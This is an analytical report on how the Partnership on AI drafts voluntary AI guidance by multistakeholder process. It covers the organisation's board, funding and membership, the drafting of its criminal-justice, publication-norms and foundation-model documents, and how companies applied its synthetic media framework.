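# How the Partnership on AI drafts AI norms by multistakeholder consensus

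## What the Partnership on AI is and who takes part

The Partnership on AI (PAI) is a nonprofit organisation in San Francisco. It brings together companies, universities, media organisations and civil society groups (non-commercial groups outside government, such as human rights and digital rights organisations) to write recommended practices for people who build and use artificial intelligence. Its topics have included how to label AI-generated video, when to hold back research that others could misuse, and how to treat the workers who prepare training data. PAI's *About Us* describes it as neither a trade group nor an advocacy organisation. PAI calls its members partners.

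PAI publishes voluntary recommended practices, which no law requires anyone to follow and PAI does not enforce. It writes them through a multistakeholder process, in which companies, civil society, academics and others take part. Because PAI cannot compel anyone to follow the practices, much depends on who is involved in writing them and on what terms.

### Founding

*Progress Through Partnership*, the Partnership on AI's ten-year timeline, names five companies as the organisation's founders in 2016: Amazon, Facebook (now Meta), Google, IBM and Microsoft. Apple joined early enough that most later accounts count it as a sixth founder. Data & Society (2017), a nonprofit research institute, already listed Apple as a founder when announcing its own membership in May 2017.

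Partnership on AI's older *Frequently Asked Questions* page says that a group of AI researchers at those six companies led the effort. It lists four goals: to develop and share best practices, advance public understanding of AI, provide an open platform for discussion, and foster socially beneficial uses of the technology. It also says that PAI is not a lobbying organisation, though it intends to be a resource for policymakers.

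Nonprofits gained an equal share of the board in 2017, when six not-for-profit directors joined, and the older page treats this as the point when PAI became a multistakeholder organisation. That is hard to reconcile with PAI's current governance page, *Transparency and Governance*, which attributes the founding to a coalition of technology companies, civil society organisations and academic institutions. The timeline and the older page both show the companies coming first, and the six companies also provided the original multi-year grants.

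### The partners

Membership grew quickly and then more slowly. PAI had more than 80 member organisations at its second all-partner meeting in November 2018, according to a PAI text reposted by the jobs site PowerToFly. AI and Faith, itself a partner, put the number at over 100 around the time of the September 2019 London meeting. PAI had 119 partners in 17 countries in 2023 and 128 partners in 2024. PAI's *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026) reports more than 150 partners in over 20 countries.

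Those totals leave out some turnover. Partnership on AI's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) records 17 new partners and a net gain of nine, so about eight must have left. McKinsey, Samsung and Inflection AI were on the industry list for 2023 but not on the lists for 2024 and 2025. The best-known partner to leave is the digital rights group Access Now, which resigned in 2020.

The Partnership on AI's *2023 Annual Report* (2024) gives the latest breakdown by sector: 74 civil society organisations, 26 academic organisations and 19 companies. Companies therefore made up 16% of the partners. The categories are loose. PAI counted OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, as civil society, along with Software.org, the foundation of the software industry's trade association. Grant-making foundations such as Ford and MacArthur are in the same category, and media organisations have no category of their own. Reclassifying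 a few partners would still leave companies a small minority. But the number of partners from each sector is weak evidence of influence, because PAI's published rules do not give each partner a vote on guidance.

### The board

PAI's formal rules about balance apply to its board. According to its governance page, the bylaws require equal numbers of directors from for-profit companies and not-for-profit organisations. The founders held the original company seats, with Google and DeepMind sharing one that rotated each year. A later revision opened the company seats to businesses of all kinds and set a plan to reach 18 directors within three years. PAI's announcement of the changes, *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board*, uses slightly softer wording, describing a "multistakeholder balance" between for-profit entities and public benefit ones, which include public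 bodies and universities as well as nonprofits.

The board appears to have met the rule in 2024. PAI reported 19 voting directors in its tax return for that year, Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026). Besides the chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, nine worked for companies (Amazon, Apple, Capital One, DeepMind, IBM, Intel, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and nine came from bodies such as the BBC, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Ford Foundation and Brown University.

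This count treats OpenAI as a company. If PAI had still classified it as civil society, as it did a year earlier, the board would have had eight directors from companies and ten from nonprofits. The fourteen directors thanked in PAI's report for 2023 split evenly if OpenAI is counted as a nonprofit, but eight to six in favour of companies if it is counted as a company. That list may include people who left during the year, so it does not prove a breach of the rule. Whether the numbers are equal still depends on how PAI classifies a borderline organisation, and anyone copying the rule would do well to write the classification down.

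For most of PAI's history, its chair came from a technology company, first Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and then Jerremy Holland of Apple. PAI has since announced that Jatin Aythora, who directs research and development at the BBC, succeeded Holland.

Directors approve PAI's overall research and strategic framework, which lets them shape the subjects it takes up. They also approve every membership application, which organisations may submit at any time. They are not supposed to decide the substance or outcome of individual projects because, PAI says, directors should not be able to dictate recommendations, even when those recommendations run against the founding companies' profit interests.

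### The money

Each for-profit partner makes an annual charitable contribution to PAI. The governance page lists no amounts and no such duty for nonprofit partners. PAI used to call these payments "membership dues" on its question-and-answer page. It now describes them as non-earmarked charitable contributions and classes them as general operating support, meaning they fund the organisation as a whole and the donor gets no goods or services in return.

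The classification is meant to stop a company from buying a particular finding, and on paper it does. But an organisation that needs the same donors again next year still has some reason not to upset them, however it classifies their gifts.

PAI's promise on the governance page concerns "primary corporate funding", which leaves room for other corporate money. PAI's *Our Funding* lists a separate category of specific project funds, where funders work with staff towards explicit outputs, and does not reserve it for foundations. In December 2024 PAI announced a fund with Microsoft to support a new AI expert group, which looks like corporate money given for a specific purpose.

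The Partnership on AI (PAI) reported in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that 53% of its income was corporate and 47% philanthropic. A year earlier, it had reported 80% corporate, 14% philanthropic and 6% other. The mix could have changed that much in a year, but the 2024 report gives the same three percentages for spending, so one set may have been copied by mistake. PAI's 2024 tax return lists $9.02 million in total income, including $8.38 million in contributions, but doesn't separate companies from foundations. The remaining 7% came from rent and other small items, which roughly matches the 6% reported as "other". The 2025 split is therefore safer to use.

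The return shows that PAI received $33.3 million in contributions from 2020 to 2024. US charities must add up the amounts by which individual donors' giving exceeds 2% of the charity's total support. For PAI, that threshold was about $700,000 per donor over the five years. The excess came to $15.0 million, so donors above the threshold gave at least 45% of the contributions. The calculation does not identify these donors, who could be companies or private foundations.

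PAI has smaller reserves to absorb the loss of a donor than it once had. The filings collected in ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society* show that PAI took in $17.7 million and spent $3.8 million in 2017 and 2018 combined. It then ran a deficit every year from 2019 to 2023. Its net assets fell from $13.9 million to $6.6 million before a surplus of about $650,000 in 2024.

Foundations have since added to the Partnership's philanthropic funding. The MacArthur Foundation made a 2025 grant of $750,000 over a little more than three years (MacArthur Foundation, *Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society*), and in May 2026 the Partnership announced $500,000 from Humanity AI, a pooled philanthropic fund (Partnership on AI, 2026). Like some companies, MacArthur has more than one role in the Partnership. It is both a partner and a donor, and one of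 its staff, Eric Sears, was the board's founding vice-chair.

### Three kinds of influence

An organisation can influence PAI by holding a board seat, giving it money, or joining a group that drafts a document. The parity rule applies only to board seats. PAI's governance page contains no rule that balances income between sectors or requires drafting groups to include as many people from nonprofits as from companies.

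The people close to the drafting can also come from fewer countries than the membership. In 2023, PAI's steering committees, the small invited groups that advise its programmes, had 74 members from six countries, while its partners came from 17.

The three routes overlap in practice. In 2023 Apple was a corporate donor, its employee Jerremy Holland became chair of PAI's board, and PAI published a white paper on privacy and demographic data in collaboration with the company. PAI's *Funding Disclosure* for a study acknowledged Apple's contributions and stated that PAI had paid the whole cost of the study itself, including two virtual meetings. Such disclosure is useful to readers but does not remove the overlap.

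The rule about project content limits only what the board may decide as a board. A director can still advise on a project in another capacity, and so can a colleague from the director's employer. For example, Lori McGlinchey of the Ford Foundation and Martin Tisné of the AI Collaborative were both directors in 2024 and sat on the steering committee for PAI's work on philanthropy.

PAI's broader claim to independence has hardly changed in years. In its *2019 Annual Report* (2021) and on its current governance page, it promises "independent determinations" to which partners will "collectively contribute, but never individually dictate." This promise rules out control only by a single partner. Several companies with the same interest could still steer a text toward that interest, and the safeguard against that would have to come from the make-up of the drafting group.

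### Consensus, buy-in and legitimacy

PAI often describes the results of its process as consensus. It celebrated "successes in consensus-building" in its *Annual Report 2020* and referred to "consensus-based frameworks" in its report for 2024, but defined the term in neither. The word is best read as meaning that PAI's staff report broad agreement, which does not commit any single partner to the text.

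Standards bodies define consensus more strictly. ISO/IEC Guide 2, the vocabulary shared by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines it as general agreement with no sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. It also requires a process that tries to take all parties' views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments, but it does not require unanimity. If drafters claim consensus while a major group still opposes them on a substantial issue, objectors can cite this definition to show that there is none.

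PAI's governance page contains no rule for voting on guidance, recording dissent or blocking publication, and neither do its question-and-answer page, its *About Us* page or its tax return. Such a rule might exist in the bylaws or in the terms of a particular project. PAI states in the tax return that it makes its governing documents available on reasonable request, and an organisation thinking of joining should probably ask for them. Until it has an answer, it should not assume that its objection could stop a document or that readers would learn of it.

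PAI seeks agreement partly to gain buy-in, the willingness of those who must act on guidance to accept and use it. After its 2026 forum in Geneva, PAI praised Switzerland's participatory and unhurried style of government, saying its solutions tend to be "ones people actually want to implement". This argument is strong when guidance is voluntary, since a company that dislikes the text can ignore it.

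Legitimacy is the standing that guidance has because those it affects had a fair say in it. Horvitz came close to this idea when he recalled, in MacArthur Foundation's *Leveraging Diversity to Advance Beneficial AI*, that the founders wanted "a deep sense of a democratic process", with perspectives balanced between civil society, industry, academia and philanthropy. Guidance can have either buy-in or legitimacy without the other. Companies may readily accept guidance that requires little of them, even if the people their systems affect had no part in it, while guidance produced through a very fair process may go unused.

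PAI has conceded a weakness in its legitimacy. In its account of the Geneva forum, it wrote that AI governance gatherings, including its own, are often "prohibitive in practice" for civil society and for participants from the Global South because they cluster in expensive cities that are hard to reach.

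## How guidance is drafted, from choice of topic to publication

PAI has published criteria for choosing topics and a description of the meetings its partners can join, but *Our Approach*, its account of how it works, contains no fixed procedure for writing a document. In practice, PAI's staff choose a topic, gather a group, hold workshops, write a draft and publish it with a disclaimer. For some documents, they also ask the public for comments.

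Three Partnership on AI documents show how these steps work. *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* (2019) concerns statistical tools that courts use to predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) is a white paper on publication norms, the shared expectations about how to publish AI research that others could misuse. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) is for organisations that release foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

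### Choosing a topic

The Partnership on AI (PAI) adopted its current criteria for choosing topics around 2021, when it renewed its strategic plan after consulting nearly 100 partners. PAI's *Our Process* lists separate criteria for convenings, where people meet to discuss a problem, and workstreams, which produce recommendations. A topic suits a convening if it needs views from several sectors, poses a serious problem on which people may disagree, and calls for AI researchers' expertise.

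PAI applies more practical tests to a workstream. PAI must have the skills, experts and data it needs, and something concrete to say in the public interest. The topic must fit PAI's other projects. Partners should show commitment, such as funding and engagement, and there should be some prospect that they will adopt the recommendations.

These lists can conflict. Disagreement is a reason to hold a meeting, but a workstream needs partners who will support it and might use the result. A topic that companies find uncomfortable could therefore get a meeting but never become guidance. The lists also do not weight their criteria or identify who applies them, so they would not settle a dispute over what to work on.

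Anyone running a similar process faces the same choice of topic. The parties will probably produce a usable text if they already half agree on the question. They have more need to discuss a more divisive question, but the resulting text may have less substance.

Outside events did much to determine the topics of PAI's first two documents, which grew out of work that began before the 2021 criteria. California's Senate Bill 10, which would have required risk assessment tools in pretrial detention decisions, prompted the 2019 report. The work on publication norms took place while OpenAI was releasing the GPT-2 language model in stages, for fear of misuse, and NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, was starting to require statements on the broader impact of research. Events like these mean that some readers will have a decision to make, which is a good reason to choose a topic even if agreement looks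 unlikely.

### Forming a group

PAI next chooses between open and invited participation. It generally invites people to its core groups and opens some workshops and comment periods to everyone. An invited group can be small enough to work on a text, and staff can balance its membership. Open participation brings in people the staff do not know and gives those affected a better claim to have had a say.

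For the foundation model guidance, PAI formed its Safety Critical AI Steering Committee in December 2022. PAI's *Prioritizing Safety and Responsibility* lists committee members from the ACLU, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, the philanthropic Omidyar Network, and research centres in Canada, the US and the UK. A separate working group helped develop the text in the summer of 2023.

The website version of *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* lists 15 members of that working group, two of them PAI staff. Of the other 13, eight worked for companies: Anthropic, Apple, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other five came from research and policy organisations, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Company employees therefore made up 62% of the members from outside PAI, although companies made up 16% of PAI's partners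 that year.

There is a reasonable case for this, since the guidance is about what model developers should do, and they know their own release practices best. PAI also consulted a wider group of people from over 40 institutions. But the group that worked most closely on the text did not have the equal split that PAI requires on its board. Jerremy Holland of Apple belonged to that group while he chaired the board.

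### Holding workshops

In May 2020, PAI and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a nonprofit research group, held two public consultations for the publication norms project. The institute then made six proposals of its own, including extra pages for authors to discuss impacts, a network of peers and a reformed peer review process.

In the white paper, PAI's staff similarly suggested flexible page limits, a database of expert reviewers and a separate review for risky papers. They did not credit particular ideas to particular meetings, and NeurIPS had already left impact statements out of its page limit, so the overlap suggests but does not prove that the ideas came from a meeting. PAI did not include the institute's proposal that researchers publish their expected results among its six recommendations.

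The project also included small consultations, a workshop at NeurIPS in 2020, and research into how biosecurity and cybersecurity handle dangerous findings. On its project page, the Partnership on AI invited comments on questions and unfinished tools, such as a guide for researchers assessing their own work. Showing unfinished material lets outsiders influence the questions as well as the answers, and see what is later dropped. One idea on the page was a certificate for researchers who followed the advice of an expert panel. The white paper kept the idea of a pool of experts as possible further work but left out the certificate.

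IBM co-hosted the workshop that formally began the foundation model project in April 2023, and PAI disclosed IBM's role. A corporate host can bring useful expertise but may have an interest in the outcome, so readers should at least know who the host was.

### Writing the draft

Staff wrote the 2019 report with around 30 to 40 partner organisations, which made suggestions or wrote parts of it. PAI's working group on fairness, transparency and accountability contributed heavily. A staff member led each of the later documents. Rosie Campbell led the writing of the white paper, and Madhulika Srikumar led the work on the foundation model guidance.

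Partners who write part of a text are more likely to know the subject in detail and to defend the finished text. They may also want to negotiate every sentence. A staff author can keep the style consistent and settle disputes, but this gives the author more power over what counts as the group's view. That power is easier to accept if the staff explain where people disagreed.

PAI must also decide whether to name contributors. The opening note of the 2019 report gives only the rough number of partners and the name of the working group. The white paper names nine people who made significant contributions and 20 who gave feedback. Two of the nine worked for technology companies (Google and ServiceNow). So did eight of the 20, counting OpenAI as a company and including people who also held university posts. Company employees were a minority on both lists, but not in the later working group on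 foundation models.

Nobody could make that comparison without the names. Anonymity may make it easier for people to criticise their own industry, but PAI could still publish a count by sector.

### Recording a split in 2019

According to the Partnership on AI, an "overwhelming majority" of the experts it consulted for the 2019 report thought the tools then in use were not ready to help decide whether to detain someone without an individual hearing. PAI's members did not agree on whether a better tool could ever justify such a detention.

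The authors dealt with this by setting ten minimum requirements, which people on either side could accept:

1. Training data must measure what the tool is supposed to predict.
2. Developers must measure and reduce statistical bias.
3. Tools must not merge different predictions, such as missing court and committing a crime, into one score.
4. Users must be able to interpret the predictions easily.
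5. Tools must give confidence estimates.
6. Users must attend training on the tools' limits.
7. Policymakers must ensure that the tools reflect public policy goals.
8. Designs and training data must be open to outside research and criticism.
9. Tools must keep records that allow defendants to challenge a result.
10. Jurisdictions must evaluate, monitor and audit the tools after deployment.

People can agree on a requirement while disagreeing about whether anyone will ever meet it, as the first requirement shows. Courts usually have records of arrests, not of who actually committed a crime, and police arrest some groups more often than others for the same conduct. The report said that developers would need a second source of data to correct for this and a way to check the correction, and that no tool was known to have been built with such methods. Supporters of the tools can treat this as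 a research agenda, and opponents can treat it as a reason to stop.

The section on the report's objectives states the disagreement openly, but much of the detail is in footnotes. According to one footnote, many civil society partners had already taken a public position. It cites a statement by 115 civil rights and technology policy organisations that wanted every pretrial detention to follow an evidentiary hearing, not a machine's prediction. According to another, some experts within PAI opposed the tools because they doubted that anyone could collect good enough data.

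The split also affects what the tools are compared with. Many experts wanted to compare them with current practice, including judges' decisions. The report described wider support for comparing them with other possible reforms, and said legislatures should do so where feasible. A tool could improve on a bad bail system and still be worse than replacing that system in some other way.

The report's conclusion leaves jurisdictions two options. They could stop using the tools in detention decisions until someone shows that the problems are solved, or they could try to improve the tools, with the ten requirements as a minimum. According to the report, probably no existing tool would meet properly set standards on all ten.

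This is a useful way to handle disagreement, since a legislator can learn where the experts agree and disagree. It would be more useful with numbers, because readers cannot tell from phrases such as "some of the experts" how large each side was, or whether companies and civil society groups mostly took different sides.

PAI also claims too much in the opening note, where it describes the report as an attempt to give the widely held views of the AI research community "as a whole". Between 30 and 40 of PAI's more than 80 partners contributed, and the report was based on consultations and published literature, not a survey. PAI's narrower claim about the experts it consulted is easier to support.

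### Publishing without agreement in 2021

The white paper on publication norms appeared on 6 May 2021, after two years of convenings. Its six recommendations are for three audiences:

- **Individual researchers** should disclose more in their papers, including their motivation, the possible consequences and the computing power they used. They should also make discussion of consequences a normal part of research.
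- **Research leaders** should review possible consequences earlier in a project, and commend researchers who identify negative ones.
- **Conferences and journals** should make engagement with consequences part of peer review. They should also set up a separate process to evaluate papers by risk.

The two recommendations for conferences and journals need to be separate because authors might otherwise hide risks to protect their chances of publication. In ordinary peer review, authors should get credit for carefully describing a serious danger. A separate, multidisciplinary panel would then consider whether to redact the paper, release it in stages or withhold it.

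The staff chose these audiences partly because they are closest to research and peer review. They also wrote that these groups were well represented in PAI's community and had been the most active in its meetings. The groups were probably more willing to act on the advice because they had helped shape it. But this choice also meant that attendance influenced who received recommendations. For example, the staff left recommendations for funders to possible later versions, even though PAI's project page had asked whether grant applications should discuss risks.

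PAI admitted the field had no consensus. Some researchers thought the consequences of their work were outside their remit. Others felt responsible but did not know what to do. Even those who wanted to ensure good outcomes disagreed about which methods would work and how to weigh open science against possible harm.

The staff published anyway because they thought fast-moving AI research required "action under uncertainty". They had concluded that researchers do have a part to play in reducing harm, which was the most basic point of disagreement. PAI presented the paper as a first step and a basis for discussion, and did not claim consensus in the stricter ISO sense.

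Publishing was a sensible choice given how open the staff were about the lack of agreement. Waiting might have produced recommendations that more researchers would follow, and it would have avoided provoking people who already disliked the idea. But more meetings might not have resolved a disagreement about values, and norms were forming with or without PAI. NeurIPS had introduced its impact statement in 2020 and a checklist for papers in 2021.

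They also warned that the benefits might not justify the extra work, that researchers might come to resent it as box-ticking, and that a review could create false confidence. Authors might play down their contribution to avoid discussing its risks, and a published list of possible misuses could help someone planning harm.

### Taking public comments in 2023 and 2024

PAI released the foundation model guidance as a draft on 24 October 2023, eight days before the UK's AI Safety Summit. PAI gave the public about 12 weeks to comment, until 15 January 2024 (Partnership on AI, 2023).

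The draft had 22 guidelines: five for research and development, six for the period before deployment, four for the period after it, and seven for wider effects on society. A developer could choose one of three capability levels and one of four release types, from closed development to open access, and the website then listed the guidelines for that combination.

Many guidelines separate "baseline" practices, a suggested minimum, from "recommended" ones that go further. In the later checklist for the most advanced models under closed development, paying data workers above a local living wage is a baseline practice, but publishing information about internal risk management is only recommended. With two tiers, drafters can keep a practice that some participants will not accept as a minimum by listing it as recommended. PAI has not explained how it sorted the practices, so it is unclear how often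 it used the tiers this way.

PAI asked for comments through the website. On the day of release, chief executive Rebecca Finlay also emailed partners to ask for their comments and for help spreading the word. Singer, an Apple employee, forwarded the email to a public mailing list of the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards (Singer 2023). The draft did not list specific questions. A general request leaves room for objections that the drafters did not expect, but PAI could also have asked specific questions, which would have made the answers easier to compare.

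*Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024), published in July 2024, was the main response. It deals with models whose weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are openly available, and draws on a workshop that PAI held in April 2024 with GitHub, a platform for sharing software. It covers organisations that adapt models, host them or build applications with them, as well as the original developers.

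Srikumar and colleagues included a table of "initial workshop consensus" that matches 15 safety measures to the organisations responsible. Question marks show which roles still need exploring, and seven of the measures have at least one. This is an easy and honest way to publish partial agreement, but the table does not show who disagreed. The document assigns content moderation to hosting services but treats checks before upload as optional, partly because such checks could make a host look like a publisher. GitHub is itself a hosting service, so it would have been useful to include whether it argued for that position.

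In November 2024 the Partnership on AI (PAI) issued an expanded version with three checklists. Its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) attributes the expansion to public comments about the roles of different organisations. But PAI was already planning to work on shared responsibility, which the October 2023 draft had listed as a next step. The comments may have confirmed that priority or made it more urgent.

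At least one definition also became looser. The website's test for the most advanced category is whether a model meets any of four criteria. Under the November checklist, a model "could be considered" part of that category if it meets at least some of them. The checklist's wording gives developers more room to argue that a model falls outside the category. PAI did not explain the change or link it to a comment.

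Neither the July announcement nor the November checklist gives the number of comments, identifies who sent them or lists the suggestions PAI rejected, so it is hard to tell how much influence the public had. An organisation copying this stage should publish the comments, with permission, and a short reply to each main point.

The revision also took longer than planned. PAI had promised it for spring 2024, and the expanded version arrived 13 months after the draft.

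### Publishing with a disclaimer

PAI's disclaimers about whose views its publications represent have become broader over time. The 2019 disclaimer states that the report should not "under any circumstances" be taken as the view of any specific member. The 2021 white paper has a similar statement and adds that individuals' contributions do not necessarily reflect their employers' views. The 2023 guidance does not claim to represent the views of even the individuals who contributed.

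The disclaimer makes it easier to take part. An employee can help with a text without asking the company to endorse every line. Civil society groups that opposed risk assessment tools could help write requirements for the tools without appearing to approve their use. PAI's staff can publish without every partner's approval and can take a position when the partners disagree.

Nobody can hold a partner to the guidance. A company can cite its work on the guidance as a sign of responsibility and still ignore any part it dislikes. Readers also cannot tell which organisations support which recommendations, so a long list of contributors is weak evidence of agreement.

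PAI uses its guidance to influence policy. In a submission to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, Partnership on AI (2024) urged the agency to promote voluntary frameworks such as PAI's own. It noted that people from over 40 institutions had worked on the guidance, but also that the submission did not reflect any particular partner's view. An official could easily mistake the number of institutions for a measure of support.

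Separate endorsements can make up for some of this. The website for the foundation model guidance quotes ten named supporters, although all ten had served on PAI's board, its steering committee or the working group. In her statement, Esha Bhandari of the ACLU praised the work and called for updated regulation of harms from automated systems, so readers can see what she supported and what she thought voluntary guidance could not replace. PAI could publish statements from objectors in the same way.

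## What companies do with the guidance after publication

The best evidence of what happens to PAI's guidance after publication comes from its framework on synthetic media (images, audio or video generated or modified by technology, usually AI). PAI required the organisations that endorsed the framework to publish accounts of how they applied it. Each organisation wrote its own, so the accounts are detailed but not independent.

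### The synthetic media framework

PAI first convened a group on AI-generated media in May 2019, according to its *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (2025). That year it also worked with the BBC and the video-focused human rights organisation WITNESS on the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a competition to build software that recognises manipulated video. In 2020 it published 12 principles for labelling manipulated media.

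The Partnership on AI (PAI) also traces the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) to conversations at its 2019 partner meeting. C2PA maintains a standard for attaching signed records of origin to media files. If PAI's account is right, those conversations may have mattered more than some of its documents.

PAI drafted the framework between January 2022 and January 2023. Its media steering committee and a working group each met every two weeks, and PAI took public comments and held sessions with startups. It reports feedback from more than 100 stakeholders and work with more than 50 organisations, so the larger number is probably a count of individuals. On the framework's website, *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, PAI calls itself the "primary arbiter" of the wording and says it deliberately limited policymakers' part in the drafting.

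Ten organisations endorsed the framework at its launch on 27 February 2023. Partnership on AI's *Industry Leaders and Advocates Launch Framework for Responsible Use of AI-Generated Media* lists seven companies (Adobe, the dating app Bumble, OpenAI, TikTok, and the synthetic media startups D-ID, Respeecher and Synthesia), two public broadcasters (the BBC and Canada's CBC/Radio-Canada) and one civil society group, WITNESS.

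*PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* (2023) has 20 numbered practices. Three apply to everyone, six to builders of tools, two to creators of media, and nine to distributors and publishers, such as broadcasters and social media platforms. Many concern disclosure, either direct (something the audience can see or hear, such as a label) or indirect (information embedded in the file, such as a watermark).

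Most of the practices start with a firm verb and then qualify it. Builders should "make best efforts to apply indirect disclosure elements" when they train models and write software. Distributors should "disclose when you confidently detect" synthetic content that others have posted. A platform with poor detection will seldom be confident, so it will seldom have to disclose anything. Another practice asks platforms to look for harmful synthetic media by "reasonable technical methods", but each platform decides what is reasonable.

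The practice is firmer for broadcasters that report on harmful synthetic media. They should label it so that "no reasonable viewer or reader could take it to not be synthetic". An outsider could judge whether a broadcaster had met that standard by watching the programme.

### What supporters promised and delivered

Supporters agreed to contribute a case study or analysis every year and to join a community of practice, where they would discuss how to apply the framework. PAI also expected them to attend one or two meetings in 2023. It said it would not audit or certify anyone, and told readers to treat the framework "like a constitution, not a set of laws".

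Eight more organisations joined the framework within seven months. Partnership on AI's *PAI Announces Google to Join Framework for Collective Action on Synthetic Media* dates Google's arrival to July 2023 and Meta's and Microsoft's to June. By 26 September, Truepic (2023), which sells tools for authenticating images, had joined alongside Code for Africa, Meedan, Thorn and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. That made 18 supporters, 11 of them companies.

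In March 2024, PAI published ten case studies by supporters and one of its own. It released five more that November (Partnership on AI, 2024). The last three, from Google, Meedan and Code for Africa, appeared by March 2025 with PAI's *From Deepfakes to Disclosure*, in which PAI said it was close to ending the collection "in its current format".

At one case a year each, the supporters would have been due to deliver 28 cases by then, 20 from the launch group and eight from those that joined later. They had delivered 18, one each. If the yearly requirement had continued, the total due would have reached 54 by December 2026.

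PAI also changed its description of the commitment. Its *Policy Recommendations from Five Case Studies Implementing PAI’s Synthetic Media Framework* describes a commitment to publish "an in-depth case study" and doesn't mention publishing one each year. Every supporter met this version of the commitment, which is a respectable result for a voluntary scheme.

The work involved was a practical reason to stop. In *From Principles to Practices* (2024), its analysis of the first 11 cases, Partnership on AI (PAI) wrote that they had taken "enormous effort and time" and that it wanted to find a shorter format. PAI also found the level of detail uneven, partly because its template let organisations choose how broad a subject to cover. Anyone copying the scheme should probably ask organisations to fill in the same short form every year, since a single essay cannot show whether an organisation's conduct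 has changed.

PAI had also promised to review the framework every year and, on its website, to revise it every year. It published analyses of the cases in March 2024, November 2024 and June 2025, which could reasonably count as reviews. The first analysis listed six possible changes, including a clearer threshold for when an edited image is "synthetic enough" to need a label. When PAI announced the last three cases, it said it would add the lessons to the framework "in the coming months".

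In August 2026, the website still carried the 20 practices of February 2023. PAI reviewed the evidence but did not revise the text, unless it has issued a new edition elsewhere. It had funding for at least some of this work. OpenAI told US senator Mark Warner in a letter that PAI would use a grant fund to enhance the framework. By 2025 PAI was moving on to a new programme about AI and human connection, which it describes as building on its media work.

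### OpenAI's image classifier

OpenAI (2024) used its case study to explain how it chose among three methods for identifying images from DALL·E 3, its image generator. Metadata is easy to add, but anyone can remove it by taking a screenshot. A determined person could also evade watermarks fairly easily. The third method was a classifier, software that estimates whether DALL·E 3 made a given image.

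In early internal tests, OpenAI's classifier for DALL·E images was over 99% accurate on unmodified images and over 95% accurate after common changes such as cropping and compression. But OpenAI would decide who could use it, so an ordinary person who came across a DALL·E image couldn't use it to check the image's origin. OpenAI chose accuracy and durability over openness, partly because its earlier classifier for AI-written text had failed. It released that classifier in January 2023 and withdrew it that July because of low accuracy and concern that people would rely on it for important decisions.

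OpenAI had not yet released the image classifier when it wrote the case, so little had changed for the public. It later invited research labs and journalism nonprofits to apply for access, according to its letter to Warner. PAI adds in its analysis that DALL·E began using the C2PA standard in 2024. Both steps are changes in conduct, and the second is close to the framework's recommendations for builders.

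It is doubtful how much PAI's framework influenced OpenAI's decisions, since OpenAI also cited the voluntary commitments it had made to the White House in July 2023 and its wish to keep up with other companies. OpenAI called the practices for builders "broadly instructive", but complained that PAI did not discuss their downsides or say who should have access to a detection tool. The clearest benefit it named was that writing the case study had prompted a useful review of its own decisions.

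PAI's summary, *How OpenAI is building disclosure into every DALL-E image*, presents the framework more favorably, as having given OpenAI guidance on how to disclose responsibly. The title is also misleading, because a classifier examines an image after it is made and adds nothing to it. OpenAI's own text is a better source on what the guidance did.

### WITNESS and the missing grandchildren

WITNESS makes no synthetic media tools, so it analysed someone else's project in *How much transparency does an artist need to provide*. The project, IAbuelas, is an Instagram account run by the Argentine artist Santiago Barros. During Argentina's military dictatorship, the authorities took around 500 children from parents they had killed or made disappear. Barros used the image generator Midjourney to combine photographs of the parents into portraits of what the children might look like as adults.

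The photographs came from the public archive of the Abuelas de Plaza de Mayo, the grandmothers who have searched for the children for decades. They praised the project but warned that only DNA matching could reliably identify anyone. WITNESS, citing media reports, wrote that Barros had not asked the grandmothers or other relatives for consent. On Instagram, only two hashtags indicated that the portraits were synthetic. Someone could have mistaken a portrait for a real likeness and been misled in their search.

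WITNESS discussed the project at a workshop in Bogotá in August 2023 and then compared it with the framework. It concluded that Barros, Instagram and Midjourney had all done too little to disclose the images' origin. It also found gaps in the framework, which gave no advice on consent for people who are dead or missing. WITNESS proposed that PAI add this advice and that everyone in the chain use more than one method of disclosure.

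The account did become private, but WITNESS attributes that to a request from the grandmothers. WITNESS says the guidance changed its own work, because it can now point startups to PAI's recommendations on consent. It does not name a startup that changed a product as a result.

The effect on PAI is easier to trace. Two of the six changes PAI listed in March 2024 repeat WITNESS's proposals almost word for word, and a third covers consent for the dead and missing. PAI's June 2025 recommendations advise creators to consult next of kin. By August 2026, PAI had included these ideas in its commentary but not in the framework on its website.

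### How strong is the evidence of use?

A citation shows only that someone thought the guidance worth mentioning. A stated commitment is stronger evidence of influence because outsiders can later check it. A change in conduct is stronger still, though the guidance may not have caused it. The table lists the main examples with a grade for each.

| Example | Grade | Who reports it, and the cause they give |
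|---|---|---|
| TikTok asked creators to label AI-generated posts and added a switch for doing so | Observed change | TikTok and PAI, which credit the framework in part |
| Meta replaced its "Made with AI" label with "AI info" | Observed change | PAI, which credits creators' reactions |
| OpenAI invited outside testers to apply for its image classifier | Observed change | OpenAI, which gives several motives |
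| D-ID consulted families before recreating dead victims of domestic violence | Change reported by the company | D-ID, which credits the framework |
| Google DeepMind adopted PAI's advice on data workers | Stated commitment | PAI |
| The BBC said it would reflect the work in its editorial guidelines "as appropriate" | Stated commitment | The BBC |
| Meta cited PAI's publication norms when it released OPT-175B | Citation | PAI |
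| US government bodies cited PAI's work | Citation | PAI |

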